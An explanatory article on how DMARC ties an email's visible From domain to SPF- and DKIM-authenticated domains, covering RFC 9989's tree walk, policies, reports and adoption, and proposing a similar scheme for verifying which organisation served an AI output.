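# DMARC's identifier alignment as a model for verifying which developer or deployer an AI output comes from

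## Email signatures and the question of who made an AI output

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) is an email standard for checking that the owner of the domain in a message's From field, the part of the address after the @ sign, has authorised its use. It builds on two older standards, SPF and DKIM, which authenticate domains but don't check that they match the one the reader sees. AI outputs raise a related problem because text, pictures and automated requests reach people and websites under some organisation's name, usually with nothing that ties the name to the output. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a signature for AI responses modelled on DKIM and a published signing policy modelled on DMARC.

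A forged email can carry a valid digital signature. For example, an email asking a bank customer to confirm a password might show service@bank.example in its From field but be signed by attacker.example. The customer's mail service checks the signature and correctly finds that attacker.example signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. The customer's mail program displays the From line, so the customer thinks the bank sent the email. The check doesn't prevent this deception because it verifies the signature of attacker.example without testing whether that domain matches the one the customer sees.

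### Domain names and signatures

A domain name is a series of labels separated by dots, such as news.bank.example. The labels form a hierarchy that runs from right to left, and whoever registers bank.example controls the names beneath it. The Domain Name System, or DNS, is the Internet's shared directory of these names. A computer sends it a name and gets back the records stored under that name. The most familiar kind gives a server's numerical (IP) address. Another kind, the TXT record, holds free text, and SPF, DKIM and DMARC all keep their data in TXT records.

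Only a domain's owner, or someone the owner has authorized, can normally change its records, so a receiver can treat a record under bank.example as coming from the bank. But almost anyone can register a domain for a few dollars, and the owner of attacker.example controls its records just as the bank controls those of bank.example.

A public-key signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. To sign a message, software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the message changes, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the public key can check whether the signature matches the message. If it does, the signer held the private key and the message is unchanged. This check doesn't show who the signer is, so email verifiers rely on the DNS for that.

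### What SPF checks

SMTP is the protocol mail servers use to pass messages along. Its draft revision by the IETF (2025), the Internet's main standards body, divides a message into an envelope and its content. The envelope holds the recipients' addresses and an originator address, which tells other servers where to report delivery errors. The sending server gives the originator address in a command named MAIL FROM. The content holds the header fields (From, To, Subject and so on) and the body. Similarly, a paper letter has a return address on the outside and a letterhead inside. The originator address can differ from the address in the From field, and an email reader normally sees only the one in the From field.

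SPF protects an email's return address, which the sending server gives in the MAIL FROM command. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) describes how a domain's owner publishes a DNS record listing the servers that may use the domain in MAIL FROM. For instance, the record "v=spf1 a -all" permits only the server at the domain's own address. When a server connects and gives an address at attacker.example in MAIL FROM, the receiver fetches the SPF record of attacker.example and checks whether it permits the server's IP address. SPF can also check the hostname the server gives when it connects.

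The forger passes SPF because he owns attacker.example and can publish a record that lists his own server. Kitterman describes a malicious sender who uses his own domain in the fields SPF checks and somebody else's in the header, and says a user who doesn't notice the mismatch "might be lulled into a false sense of security".

### What DKIM checks

DKIM, which Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, define, puts a signature inside the message itself. The signing server adds a header field named DKIM-Signature. A "d" tag in that field gives the signing domain, and an "s" tag gives a selector, a label that picks out one of the domain's keys. The server then computes two hashes and signs the second:

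- body hash = hash(message body)
- data hash = hash(chosen header fields, the DKIM-Signature field with its signature value left blank, body hash)
- signature = sign(private key, data hash)

Because the body hash goes into the data hash, one signature covers both the headers and the text. Mail servers often rewrap lines or change spacing in transit, so the signer can choose a "relaxed" setting under which such changes don't invalidate the signature.

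To check a signature with d=attacker.example and s=spring, the receiver queries the DNS for spring._domainkey.attacker.example, gets the public key, recomputes both hashes and tests the signature against them. No outside authority has to vouch for the key. Selectors let a domain's owner replace keys on a schedule, or give one to an advertising firm that sends mail on the owner's behalf. A successful check yields a single domain name, the one in the "d" tag. DKIM still works this way, but *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, a draft successor by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, had reached its ninth numbered revision by November 2026.

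DKIM requires the signature to cover the From field. This protects the field from alteration but doesn't verify that the message came from the address shown. In the forged email, attacker.example has signed a From field that shows service@bank.example, and the signature is valid.

### Why neither check is tied to the From field

The designers of SPF and DKIM knowingly allowed the domain being checked to differ from the one in the From field, because the two differ in a great deal of legitimate mail.

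Mailing lists are the standard example. When a member writes to the list, the list's server sends a copy to everyone else. Almost all lists put their own address in MAIL FROM so that delivery errors come back to them, but some leave the message's other addresses unchanged. A receiver that tested the From domain against its SPF record would find the list's server missing and could throw away a genuine message. Kitterman therefore advises against using SPF records to test any other identity unless the domain's owner has agreed to it. Timing also matters, because the receiver can run SPF as soon as it gets the MAIL command, before any of the content, including the From field, has arrived.

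DKIM deliberately separates the signer's identity from the author's. The signer may be the author's employer, a relay or a contractor, and one message can carry signatures from several of them. Crocker and colleagues left each receiver to decide whether the signing domain should match any other field. They wrote that the practical value of such matching and its resistance to attack were not well established, and they doubted how far an ordinary reader could rely on it.

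DMARC, a later standard, made this comparison a rule. A message passes only if the From domain matches a domain that SPF or DKIM has authenticated. Herr and Levine explain why in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current specification, and their reason applies to the forged bank email. Anyone who owns a domain, including a criminal, can validly sign a message, so a valid signature alone is no evidence about the name in the From field. The specification's term for the match is "alignment", which here means only that two names agree and has nothing to do with the alignment of an AI system's goals.

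*North Korean Actors Exploit Weak DMARC Security Policies to Mask Spearphishing Efforts* (2024), by the FBI, State Department and NSA, reproduces the headers of a real message forged this way. Kimsuky, a hacking group within North Korea's military intelligence service, sent the message, dated 1 January 2024, inviting an expert on North Korea to speak at a think tank's workshop for a $500 fee. Google's mail server recorded SPF and DKIM passes for a university's domain, while the From field showed the think tank's. The DMARC comparison failed, but the think tank had published a policy asking receivers to take no action on failures, and the message reached the expert's inbox.

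This was worse than the bank example in one respect. The agencies infer that the hackers had broken into the university's real email system, so the domain behind the two passes was reputable. A filter that relied on the signer's reputation would have been more likely to let the message through.

### The same question about a bank's chatbot

Now suppose that the customer visits the bank's real website, opens a chat window and asks about the terms of a loan. The answer appears under the bank's logo, but three organisations helped produce it. The developer is the AI laboratory that trained the model and offers it to other businesses. The deployer is the bank, which uses the model in its own product under its own name. The serving provider is the cloud company whose computers ran the model and returned the text. One firm can hold more than one of these roles, and a laboratory that runs its own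 chatbot in its own data centre holds all three.

If the answer is wrong and the customer loses money, all three firms have an interest in what happened, but the customer has seen only one name. The browser's encrypted connection confirms that the customer reached the bank's site, but it gives no information about the cloud company's machines behind that site. If somebody copies the text elsewhere, the connection also provides no proof of its origin that travels with the copy.

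Flores lists several ways an AI model's answer can come from somewhere other than its apparent source. A router, the software that distributes requests among models, may pass the question to a cheaper model while its operator bills for the expensive one. Someone who has obtained a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may serve them under the developer's name. An intermediary may change the answer on its way to the customer. If the parties disagree about what happened, nobody has evidence, and the account of whoever controlled the system prevails. As of August 2026, Flores knew of no serving provider that signs its responses. His own scheme is an individual's draft with no official status as a standard, and the public register it depends on does not yet exist.

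A chatbot's answer is one of three kinds of output whose origin may be in doubt:

- **A model response** is the text or data that a model returns to whoever queried it. The recipient chose whom to contact, and wants to know whether the expected party and model really answered.
- **A media file** is an image, a recording or a video, such as an advertisement the bank made with the laboratory's video model. It can pass through many hands, and the person who finally sees it may never have dealt with the bank, the laboratory or the cloud company.
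- **An agent's request** comes from software in which a model chooses and carries out actions. The bank's assistant might ask an airline's website to refund a customer's ticket. Here the recipient is the airline, which has to decide whether the request really comes from the bank.

Among AI outputs, a request from an agent is most like email, because it arrives unsolicited from an unknown sender and includes the name that sender claims. The recipient of a model response started the conversation and already expects the reply to come from a particular developer or deployer, so that case is least like email.

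### Four claims that people run together

"This came from the bank" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another. The table compares the forged email with the chatbot's answer, assuming the cloud company has begun to sign the outputs it serves.

| Claim | Forged email | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | attacker.example | The cloud company |
| Who is named | bank.example | The bank |
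| Who authorised the use of the name | Nobody | The bank, in a private contract |
| Which model did the computing | SPF and DKIM do not address how anyone composed the text | The laboratory's model, if the cloud company is honest |

The top two rows have the same form in both columns: one party signed and another is named. Software that compares only those two names can't distinguish the honest chatbot from the forged email. The third row distinguishes them, but the customer can't see the contract that would settle it. Email has the same difficulty with firms that send newsletters for their clients. Herr and Levine note that a domain's owner still has no generally accepted way to publish a list of outside domains that may sign for it. An advertising firm can sign with a key that its client has placed under the client's domain, so that the signer's name matches the displayed name. If the firm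 signs only under its own domain, the signature cannot produce a DMARC pass for the client's name.

According to Herr and Levine, a DMARC pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain for that message, but not that the message is honest or safe. A pass also does not identify a person, because SPF and DKIM authenticate domains. As the university's case shows, an intruder with access to a domain's mail system can obtain the same passes as its legitimate users. A failure is only weak evidence that a message was unauthorised, since some authorised messages also fail.

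The fourth claim has no counterpart in email, where nobody expects a signature to show what software drafted the text. For AI outputs it is often the point of the inquiry, because the bank is paying for a particular model and may have tested only that one. Flores states explicitly that a serving provider can sign a false model name and produce a cryptographically valid signature. He argues that the signature still has value, because the provider can no longer deny having made the statement. That would help the bank in a dispute once it had other grounds to suspect a substitution, but it would not help the bank detect one.

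## How DMARC matches the signer to the displayed sender

DMARC requires the displayed domain to match an authenticated one, a comparison that SPF and DKIM leave out. A consortium of companies that included Google, Microsoft, PayPal and Bank of America developed it. Their specification appeared in 2015 as RFC 7489, part of the numbered series in which the Internet's technical standards appear. That document was informational and did not come from the IETF's own working groups. In May 2026 the IETF replaced it with RFC 9989, a standards-track document edited by Herr and Levine. Both versions require the domains to match. The largest change is in how a receiver works out whether two different domain names belong to the same organisation.

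### The receiver's procedure

A receiving mail server should run the DMARC test while the sending server is still connected, so that it can refuse the message if necessary. With the forged bank email, the steps are:

1. The receiver takes the domain from the From field. This is the Author Domain, here bank.example.
2. It looks for a DMARC policy record, in which the domain's owner states how receivers should treat messages that fail. The receiver asks the DNS for a TXT record at _dmarc.bank.example and, if it finds none, tries names higher in the hierarchy. If there is no record at any of them, DMARC does not apply and the procedure ends.
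3. It collects the authenticated identifiers, meaning the domains whose use SPF or DKIM has confirmed. SPF contributes the domain in MAIL FROM, if the check passed. DKIM contributes the signing domain of every valid signature. For this email, both yield attacker.example.
4. It tests each authenticated identifier for alignment with the Author Domain.
5. It returns "pass" if at least one of them aligns and "fail" if none does. Since attacker.example does not align with bank.example, the forged email fails.

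If a DNS query fails during the check, DMARC produces no pass or fail result. The receiver can then deliver the message anyway or defer it so that the sending server tries again later.

The procedure needs exactly one Author Domain. A forger may try to exploit that by putting two addresses at different domains in the From field, hoping that the receiver will skip the test and that the customer's mail program will still show the bank's address. Herr and Levine say that most such messages are abusive or unwanted, and they allow a receiver to refuse them before applying DMARC. A receiver that wants to test one can run the procedure for each domain and apply the strictest policy among the domains that fail.

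### Why the test uses the From field

DMARC's designers based its check on the From field because readers use that field to see who wrote to them. Forgers have targeted it throughout the history of email for the same reason. It is also the only field identifying a message's source that every message must contain.

The designers also considered matching the signer to the Sender field, which is meant to name a party that re-sends somebody else's message, such as a mailing list. But mail programs handle this field inconsistently, and a reader may never see it. If a match with Sender were enough, the forger could leave service@bank.example in the From field, put mailer@attacker.example in the Sender field and sign as attacker.example. The message would pass, and the customer would still think the bank had sent it. Allowing a match with either field would also leave receivers unsure whose policy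 to apply.

So the comparison has to use the name the reader relies on. DMARC does this only for the address, because it does not test the free-text name that mail programs often show beside the address or instead of it.

### The matching rule

Let a be the Author Domain and d an authenticated identifier, and let org(x) stand for the organisational domain of x, the highest domain above x that is still under the same administrative authority. Then:

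- strict alignment holds if a = d
- relaxed alignment holds if org(a) = org(d)
- the message passes if at least one d aligns with a

Capital letters make no difference to the comparison. The domain's owner chooses between strict and relaxed alignment, separately for SPF and DKIM, and gets relaxed alignment by default. If bank.example is the bank's organisational domain, the rule gives these results:

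| Author Domain (a) | Authenticated identifier (d) | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank.example | bank.example | Aligned | Aligned |
| news.bank.example | bank.example | Not aligned | Aligned |
| news.bank.example | mail.bank.example | Not aligned | Aligned |
| bank.example | attacker.example | Not aligned | Not aligned |

Large organisations rarely send all their mail under one domain name. With relaxed alignment, a bank can send newsletters from news.bank.example, collect delivery errors at mail.bank.example, and still pass DMARC's alignment test. According to Herr and Levine, nearly all domain owners have found relaxed alignment sufficient.

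DMARC requires only one aligned identifier because legitimate mail often fails the other check. For example, a customer may have given the bank a university alumni address that forwards to her real mailbox. The university's server is not in the bank's SPF record, so the forwarded message will probably fail SPF. The DKIM signature normally survives forwarding, and that alone is enough for the message to pass DMARC. This rule also helps attackers, since they too need only one aligned identifier.

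### Finding the organisational domain

Relaxed alignment depends on finding org(x), which cannot be determined from the form of a name alone. Taking the last two labels works for news.bank.example but not for www.bbc.co.uk, because many unrelated British businesses register their names under co.uk. Standards writers call a suffix like co.uk, com or org a public suffix domain.

In RFC 9989 the receiver finds the organisational domain by a series of DNS queries called a tree walk:

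1. Query the DNS for a DMARC record at the full name, with the label _dmarc in front.
2. If the record contains the tag psd=y or psd=n, stop.
3. Otherwise remove the leftmost label and query again. If the starting name has eight labels or more, cut it down to its last seven labels at this point.
4. Continue one label at a time until a tag ends the walk or no labels remain.

The shortcut in step 3 limits the walk to eight queries, however long the name is. For an address at a.b.c.d.e.f.g.h.i.j.mail.example.com, which has thirteen labels, the receiver queries the full name, jumps to g.h.i.j.mail.example.com and then removes one label at a time until it reaches com. Without the limit, an attacker could send mail from names with hundreds of labels and make the receiver perform hundreds of queries for each one. Herr and Levine chose eight because the longest names they had seen in use had seven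 labels, and they wanted to leave room for growth.

The letters psd stand for "public suffix domain". An operator of a suffix such as com can publish psd=y to show that the names beneath it belong to separate organisations. A domain's owner can publish psd=n to declare that the domain is the top of its own organisation. If neither tag is present, the receiver has to infer the boundary from where it found records. It goes through them from the longest name to the shortest and applies these rules:

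- A record with psd=n marks the organisational domain itself.
- A record with psd=y means that the organisational domain is one label below it. This rule does not apply to a record at the name where the walk began.
- If no record settles the matter in either of these ways, the organisational domain is the shortest name that has a record.
- If the receiver found no records, the starting name is its own organisational domain.

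The specification works through three cases for the starting name a.mail.example.com:

| Records the receiver finds | Organisational domain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At mail.example.com and example.com, with neither tag | example.com | It is the shortest name with a record |
| At mail.example.com, with psd=n | mail.example.com | Its owner has declared it the top of an organisation |
| Only at com, with psd=y | example.com | It is one label below a public suffix |

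In the second case, the walk stops before reaching example.com, so it doesn't matter whether example.com also has a record. A department of a large organisation can use psd=n this way to separate itself from the rest.

To test relaxed alignment, the receiver may need to walk the DNS tree from the Author Domain and again from each authenticated identifier that differs from it. Suppose shops.example is a public suffix with a psd=y record, and two unrelated firms have registered giant.shops.example and mega.shops.example. A message has giant.shops.example in its From field, an SPF pass for mail.giant.shops.example, and a valid DKIM signature from mail.mega.shops.example. The walks from the From and SPF domains both give giant.shops.example as the organisational domain, while the walk from the DKIM domain gives mega.shops.example. Only the SPF identifier aligns, but that is enough for the message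 to pass DMARC.

The receiver takes the policy from the record at the Author Domain if there is one, and otherwise from the record at the organisational domain. If news.bank.example and bank.example both publish ordinary records, a newsletter from news.bank.example gets the policy of news.bank.example, although its organisational domain is bank.example. If neither the Author Domain nor the organisational domain has a record, the receiver can use one at the public suffix.

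The query limit can also cause a receiver to miss a record. Herr and Levine give the example of a department that publishes psd=n at b.c.d.e.f.g.example.com and sends mail from mail.a.b.c.d.e.f.g.example.com. After querying the ten-label sending name, the receiver skips to the seven-label name c.d.e.f.g.example.com and misses the department's record at the eight-label name. The department must publish a record at the full sending name for receivers to apply its own policy.

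### Why the tree walk replaced the Public Suffix List

Under RFC 7489, receivers used the Public Suffix List, a text file of the suffixes under which people can register domains, to find organisational boundaries. A receiver found the suffix that matched a domain name and added the label to its left, so www.bbc.co.uk became bbc.co.uk. *The Present and Future of the Public Suffix List*, a post by M3AAWG, an industry group that works against email abuse, counted over 9,000 entries. Volunteers maintain the list by hand, without a formal contract or a succession plan.

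The list's makers first intended it for web browsers rather than email, to prevent a site from setting cookies across a whole suffix (ICANN, 2020). Neither ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, nor the IETF controls the list.

Another problem is that many programs contain an old copy of the list. *A First Look at the Privacy Harms of the Public Suffix List* (McQuistin, Snyder and colleagues, 2023) found at least 43 open-source projects, including password managers, with outdated versions written into their code. The study was about web privacy, but a mail server with an old copy could misjudge organisational boundaries in the same way. RFC 7489 did not require a particular list or specify how often to refresh it, so two receivers could reach different verdicts on the same message.

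RFC 7489 acknowledged the weakness: "No list is guaranteed to be accurate or current." Herr quoted that warning in reply to Douglas Foster, a contributor to the IETF working group on DMARC, who had asked on its mailing list in July 2022 what problem the tree walk solved. RFC 7489 had considered climbing the hierarchy label by label, but cited the risk that attackers would use very long names to overload receivers. The tree walk addresses that risk by capping the number of queries, which was limited to five at the time of Herr's reply.

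With the tree walk, the boundaries come from records that domain owners and suffix operators publish themselves, and every receiver that follows RFC 9989 consults the same DNS. But receivers will not all switch at once, so an old receiver and a new one may find different organisational domains for the same name. Spam Resource's *From DMARCbis to DMARC* (2026) called the speed of adoption an open question but said the changes are compatible with existing uses of DMARC. Brotman's *RFC 9990*, which defines the reports that receivers send to domain owners, includes an optional field that shows whether the receiver used the list or the tree walk.

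### How relaxed alignment can let a forgery pass

Under relaxed alignment, any name within an organisation can authenticate mail for any other, so a subdomain can authenticate mail for the domain above it. Herr and Levine describe an attacker who controls the DNS records of evil.example.com, perhaps because the owner of example.com has delegated that subdomain to somebody untrustworthy. The attacker publishes an SPF record for evil.example.com that permits his own server, then sends a message with evil.example.com in MAIL FROM and foo@example.com in the From field. SPF passes for evil.example.com, and both names share the organisational domain example.com, so the message passes DMARC even though the owner of example.com never authorised it.

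An organisational domain set too high in the tree exposes many more names to impersonation. If the operator of com published a DMARC record without psd=y, a receiver could treat com as the organisational domain of almost every name under it. The owner of attacker.com could then authenticate mail as any unrelated company under com that used relaxed alignment and had not published psd=n. RFC 9989 therefore requires public suffix operators to include psd=y in any DMARC record they publish.

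The working group argued about this danger before it settled on the tree walk. In April 2022 Foster examined the several thousand private registries on the Public Suffix List. A private registry is a domain whose owner lets outside clients register names beneath it. He found 45 domains with DMARC policies at or above the point where clients register, and 40 of them specified relaxed alignment for both SPF and DKIM. Suppose host.example is one of these 40, and its clients include shop.host.example and crook.host.example. A receiver using the Public Suffix List would treat the two clients as separate organisations, but a receiver using the tree walk finds the untagged record at host.example and treats them as one, so the crook can send mail that passes as the shop's.

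Kitterman, who also wrote the SPF specification, answered that the tree walk was no worse than the list for private registries. He did not consider some of Foster's cases a major risk, such as other parts of the Scottish government being able to impersonate service.gov.scot. He planned to contact the operators of the affected domains about adding the psd tag, and in the meantime any client with a problem could publish psd=n. Publishing psd=n does protect the shop in the example, because its organisational domain becomes shop.host.example, which does not match the crook's.

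The list and the tree walk can each wrongly split one organisation or merge separate ones, so Foster overstated the difference between them when he generalised his objection in July. He expected errors in the list to split organisations, which is inconvenient, and errors in the tree walk to merge them, which is dangerous because it lets forgeries pass. But an omission from the list also merges organisations, and Foster himself had mentioned a report that attackers had already exploited one. The tree walk can also split an organisation, as he pointed out in another message, if the organisational domain has no record. Suppose news.bank.example has a record, bank.example has none, and the bank signs its newsletters as bank.example. The receiver finds two different organisational domains and the genuine newsletter fails, whereas the list would have given bank.example for both. RFC 9989 tells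 domain owners to publish a record at the organisational domain as well as at the Author Domain, which prevents this.

Foster is right, though, that safety under the tree walk depends on someone publishing the correct tag, and a small business that rents a name from a hosting company may never have heard of psd=n. Herr and Levine acknowledge in the final text that both methods can place the organisational domain too high. They suggest that domain owners periodically check the records of the public suffixes above them, perhaps weekly, and add psd=n if a suffix operator has left out its own tag.

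### What strict alignment costs

With strict alignment, the receiver checks whether two names match exactly. The attacker at evil.example.com fails because his authenticated identifier is not example.com, and the crook at host.example fails for the same reason. The comparison doesn't require a tree walk, but the receiver may still need one to find the policy record if the Author Domain doesn't have its own. To avoid tree walks entirely, an owner has to combine strict alignment with a separate policy record for every name that appears in its From addresses.

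Strict alignment requires more administration and makes genuine mail more likely to fail. A bank that signs everything as bank.example can no longer send newsletters from news.bank.example unless it adds a signature under that exact name. If it collects delivery errors at mail.bank.example, an SPF pass for that name no longer helps messages from service@bank.example pass DMARC. Contractors that send mail for the bank need keys or SPF entries under each name they use. The more of these arrangements there are, the more likely it is that somebody will forget to update one.

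An owner also has to make both SPF and DKIM alignment strict to stop the evil.example.com attack. If only DKIM alignment is strict, the attacker can still pass DMARC through SPF, since one aligned identifier is enough.

### Policy records and reports

The owner's choices are in the policy record, a short line of tags and values. The bank might publish this one at _dmarc.bank.example:

`v=DMARC1; p=quarantine; np=reject; adkim=r; aspf=r; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example`

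The "v" tag identifies the text as a DMARC record. The "adkim" and "aspf" tags set alignment for DKIM and SPF, with "r" for relaxed and "s" for strict. The "p" tag gives the owner's policy on messages that fail, and it has three possible values:

- **none**: the owner expresses no preference.
- **quarantine**: the owner considers such messages suspicious, although some may be genuine.
- **reject**: the owner considers failure a clear sign that the use of the domain is not valid.

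An "sp" tag can set a different policy for subdomains, and an "np" tag can do the same for subdomains that do not exist. The "np" tag is useful because a forger can invent a plausible name such as refunds.bank.example. The bank sends no mail from that name, so it can ask receivers to reject any mail that uses it without risking the rejection of its own messages.

Owners usually begin with "none" and use the reports to see how their domain is used. In any large organisation, somebody will have overlooked a server or not known about a contractor that sends its mail, and a strict policy would apply to that mail as well as to forgeries. Herr and Levine say an owner may need many months of reports to be sure that all its legitimate mail authenticates properly. An owner ready to try a stricter policy can add t=y, for testing, which asks receivers to apply the policy one level below the published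 one. This tag replaces an older one that let owners apply a policy to a chosen percentage of failing messages. Receivers generally applied the older tag inaccurately unless the percentage was 0 or 100.

The "rua" tag says where to send aggregate reports. These are XML files, normally daily, that summarise the mail a receiver has seen from a domain without including the text of any message. Brotman specifies that the report must show, for each sending IP address:

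- how many messages arrived
- which domain appeared in the From field
- whether SPF and DKIM produced an aligned pass
- what the receiver did with the messages

The file also lists the original SPF and DKIM results, before any comparison with the From field. A report on the forged bank email would show the bank that SPF and DKIM both passed for attacker.example but that both failed alignment. The bank would learn of the forgery even though the message never passed through its own servers.

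But a newsletter firm the bank hired would produce the same pattern if it authenticated mail only under its own domain. The receiver cannot tell the firm from the forger, so it reports the evidence to the bank, which knows whom it hired and can give the firm a signing key.

RFC 9989 recommends, but does not require, that receivers send these reports at least once a day. An owner can also request reports on individual failures, but most receivers refuse to send those because they may reveal the contents of private mail. If an owner wants reports to go to an outside company, that company must publish a DNS record agreeing to receive them. This stops a malicious owner from flooding somebody with unrequested reports.

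### Why a reject policy is only a request

A receiver makes the final decision about every message, even if the owner has published "reject". Herr and Levine state that receivers "MUST NOT" reject a message solely because of that policy, although an earlier passage in the same document uses the weaker "SHOULD NOT". The receiver also has to consider other evidence, such as the domain's usual sending patterns or the content of the message. If it has none, it must treat the failure as though the policy were "quarantine".

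The rule exists because genuine messages also fail, particularly those sent through forwarding services or mailing lists. For the same reason, a domain owner that publishes "reject" must sign its mail with DKIM and not depend on SPF alone, since SPF usually breaks when a message is forwarded. Domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish "reject".

Receivers can record why they departed from a domain owner's policy by using codes in the aggregate report, including codes for mail that came through a mailing list or from a forwarder the receiver trusts. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail in practice, and they doubt that any advice in their document will change this.

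### What a pass means

A DMARC pass confirms only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the Author Domain for that message. If the forger sends from his own domain, attacker.example, and puts it in the From field instead of bank.example, his mail can pass because he is authorised to use that domain. A receiver may still reject a message that passes.

DMARC also doesn't check the part of the address before the @ sign. If an employee found a way to send through the bank's mail system under a colleague's address, the message could still pass DMARC. The bank has to prevent that on its own servers.

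A DMARC pass is useful mainly because it lets a receiver judge the message by the domain's reputation. If bank.example has sent honest mail for years, the receiver can give some weight to that history when another message passes. A message that fails should not damage the bank's reputation, because the bank may not have sent it.

A sender can be technically authorised without the domain owner intending it. Many owners have published SPF records that cover very large ranges of servers, and anybody able to send through one of those servers may get an SPF pass. The working group discussed removing SPF from DMARC but could not agree. Herr and Levine instead suggest that an owner put a question mark before a permissive source in its SPF record, so that mail from that source does not get an SPF pass and has to rely on DKIM.

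The result also depends on the DNS, so an attacker who can feed a receiver forged DNS responses can make an unauthorised message appear to align, or a genuine one appear not to. Domain owners can reduce this risk with DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to DNS records so that receivers can detect forged ones.

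## What DMARC has and has not prevented in email

DMARC can stop a forged email only if the owner of the forged domain has published a policy of "quarantine" or "reject", known as enforcement, and the receiver acts on it. By August 2026, about 37% of the most popular web domains had such a policy. Large mail providers have partly compensated with their own rules, and unauthenticated mail has fallen sharply. But criminals can still deceive readers in ways that comparing domains cannot detect, and a good deal of legitimate mail fails DMARC.

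### How many domains publish and enforce a policy

Domain owners were slow to adopt DMARC. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of SPF records, collects earlier scans of the million most popular websites. Only 0.5% of those sites had a DMARC record in 2014. By 2018, 5.1% had one, while 49.2% had an SPF record.

Recent counts are much higher but vary with the sample, and most come from companies that sell DMARC services. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* describes a scan that his firm, Palisade, ran on 14 August 2026. Of the domains observed, 58.1% published a record, and 64.0% of those domains enforced DMARC. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) covers 1.8 million domains. According to DMARC Report, 937,931 of these had valid records and 411,935 enforced DMARC. DMARCguard (2026) scanned 5.5 million domains.

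| Sample | Date | Publish a record | Enforce | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune 500 companies | Early 2026 | 95% | Over 80% | EasyDMARC |
| 99,300 top web domains | August 2026 | 58% | 37% | Chenard |
| 1.8 million top domains | Early 2026 | 52% | 23% | EasyDMARC |
| 5.5 million domains | February 2026 | 30% | 13% | DMARCguard |

The shares fall as the samples include smaller and less popular sites. Some of those sites may send no email, but they still need a policy because a forger can put any domain in the From field.

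Scans of a fixed list of domains are more informative than counts of every DMARC record on the Internet. *DMARC policy growth 2020 through 2025* (2026) explains that dmarc.org, which promotes the standard, went several years without updating its statistics because millions of records would appear within a quarter and then mostly vanish. In some cases a large operator had published a wildcard record, a single DNS entry that covers every name under a domain, and so given a DMARC policy to tens of thousands of names that belonged to things like routers.

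*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined the public records of 129 organisations in March 2026. It found that 29% had no DMARC record and another 31% had a policy of "none", so 60% had no enforced DMARC policy against forged mail using their exact domains.

### The rules of Google, Yahoo and Microsoft

Mail providers began requiring authentication themselves instead of waiting for domain owners to act. In 2022 Google began to require some form of authentication on all mail sent to Gmail addresses. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. The post also announced stricter rules, starting in February 2024, for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail. Yahoo introduced matching rules that month. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices,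 and Guidelines* set the same threshold for mail to Outlook.com from 5 May 2025.

All three companies ask these bulk senders for roughly the same things:

- SPF and DKIM must both be in place.
- The domain must have a DMARC record, for which a policy of "none" is enough.
- The From domain must align with the domain that SPF or DKIM authenticated. Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* says explicitly that relaxed alignment will do.

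Google counts mail from a domain and all its subdomains together, and a domain that reaches the threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. A misaligned message may go to the spam folder or bounce. The FAQ lists only one penalty for a missing DMARC record, the loss of help with delivery problems, but it also gives an error code for slowing such mail down. Google introduced the penalties gradually and began rejecting more messages in November 2025. Microsoft at first sent offending mail to the junk folder. Its current help page, *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, explains to senders why their messages bounced.

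Under these rules, alignment has an effect whatever policy the domain owner publishes. If a bank publishes "none", DMARC itself gives a receiver no reason to refuse a misaligned message under the bank's name. Under Microsoft's rule, once a domain exceeds the volume threshold, every message that shows it in the From field has to align, so the rule should catch forgeries of large senders as well as those senders' own mistakes. It does not cover forgeries of a small firm that sends forty emails a day.

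Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google figures, reported in Forbes, on the effect of the 2024 rules. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages afterward, and senders sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. Valimail, a DMARC vendor, saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of that year.

It is harder to say how much fraud this prevented, because Google's totals for unauthenticated messages include both forgeries and legitimate mail, such as newsletters from companies that never set up DKIM. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reports that Gmail users complained of 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But he credits new security features in general, including a language model that blocks 20% more spam than before, so it is unclear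 how much of the decline came from the sender rules.

### Deceptions that pass the test

A criminal who cannot use bank.example can register bank-secure.example, publish correct SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it, and write to the bank's customers from there. He can also write from his own domain, attacker.example, and enter "Bank Customer Service" in the free-text name that accompanies the address. Both messages pass DMARC because he owns the domains he is using. Herr and Levine place both tricks outside the standard's scope.

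Stricter matching rules would not help here. The customer is deceived into believing that bank-secure.example belongs to the bank, and the DNS doesn't record what customers believe or which names resemble each other. The bulk-sender rules don't help much either, since a criminal can comply with them as easily as a legitimate business can.

Many scams don't need anyone else's domain. Wen lists three that were common in late 2024: fake invoices that prompt the victim to call, false celebrity endorsements, and extortion letters that include a picture of the victim's home. Receivers have to catch these by examining the content and the sender's history.

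### Authorised senders that nobody aligned

If a contractor sends email in a bank's name but signs it only under the contractor's own domain, the email fails DMARC and may never arrive if the bank's policy is "reject". The bank's mail administrators may first learn of the contractor when somebody complains.

Aggregate reports can reveal such senders sooner, but Chenard found that 20.7% of the domains with a DMARC record gave no address for receiving them. The owners of these domains have little evidence for moving beyond a policy of "none". He also found that 2.6% of domains with an SPF record had a record that failed on lookup, which can happen when it relies on too many outside services or when one of those services changes its own records.

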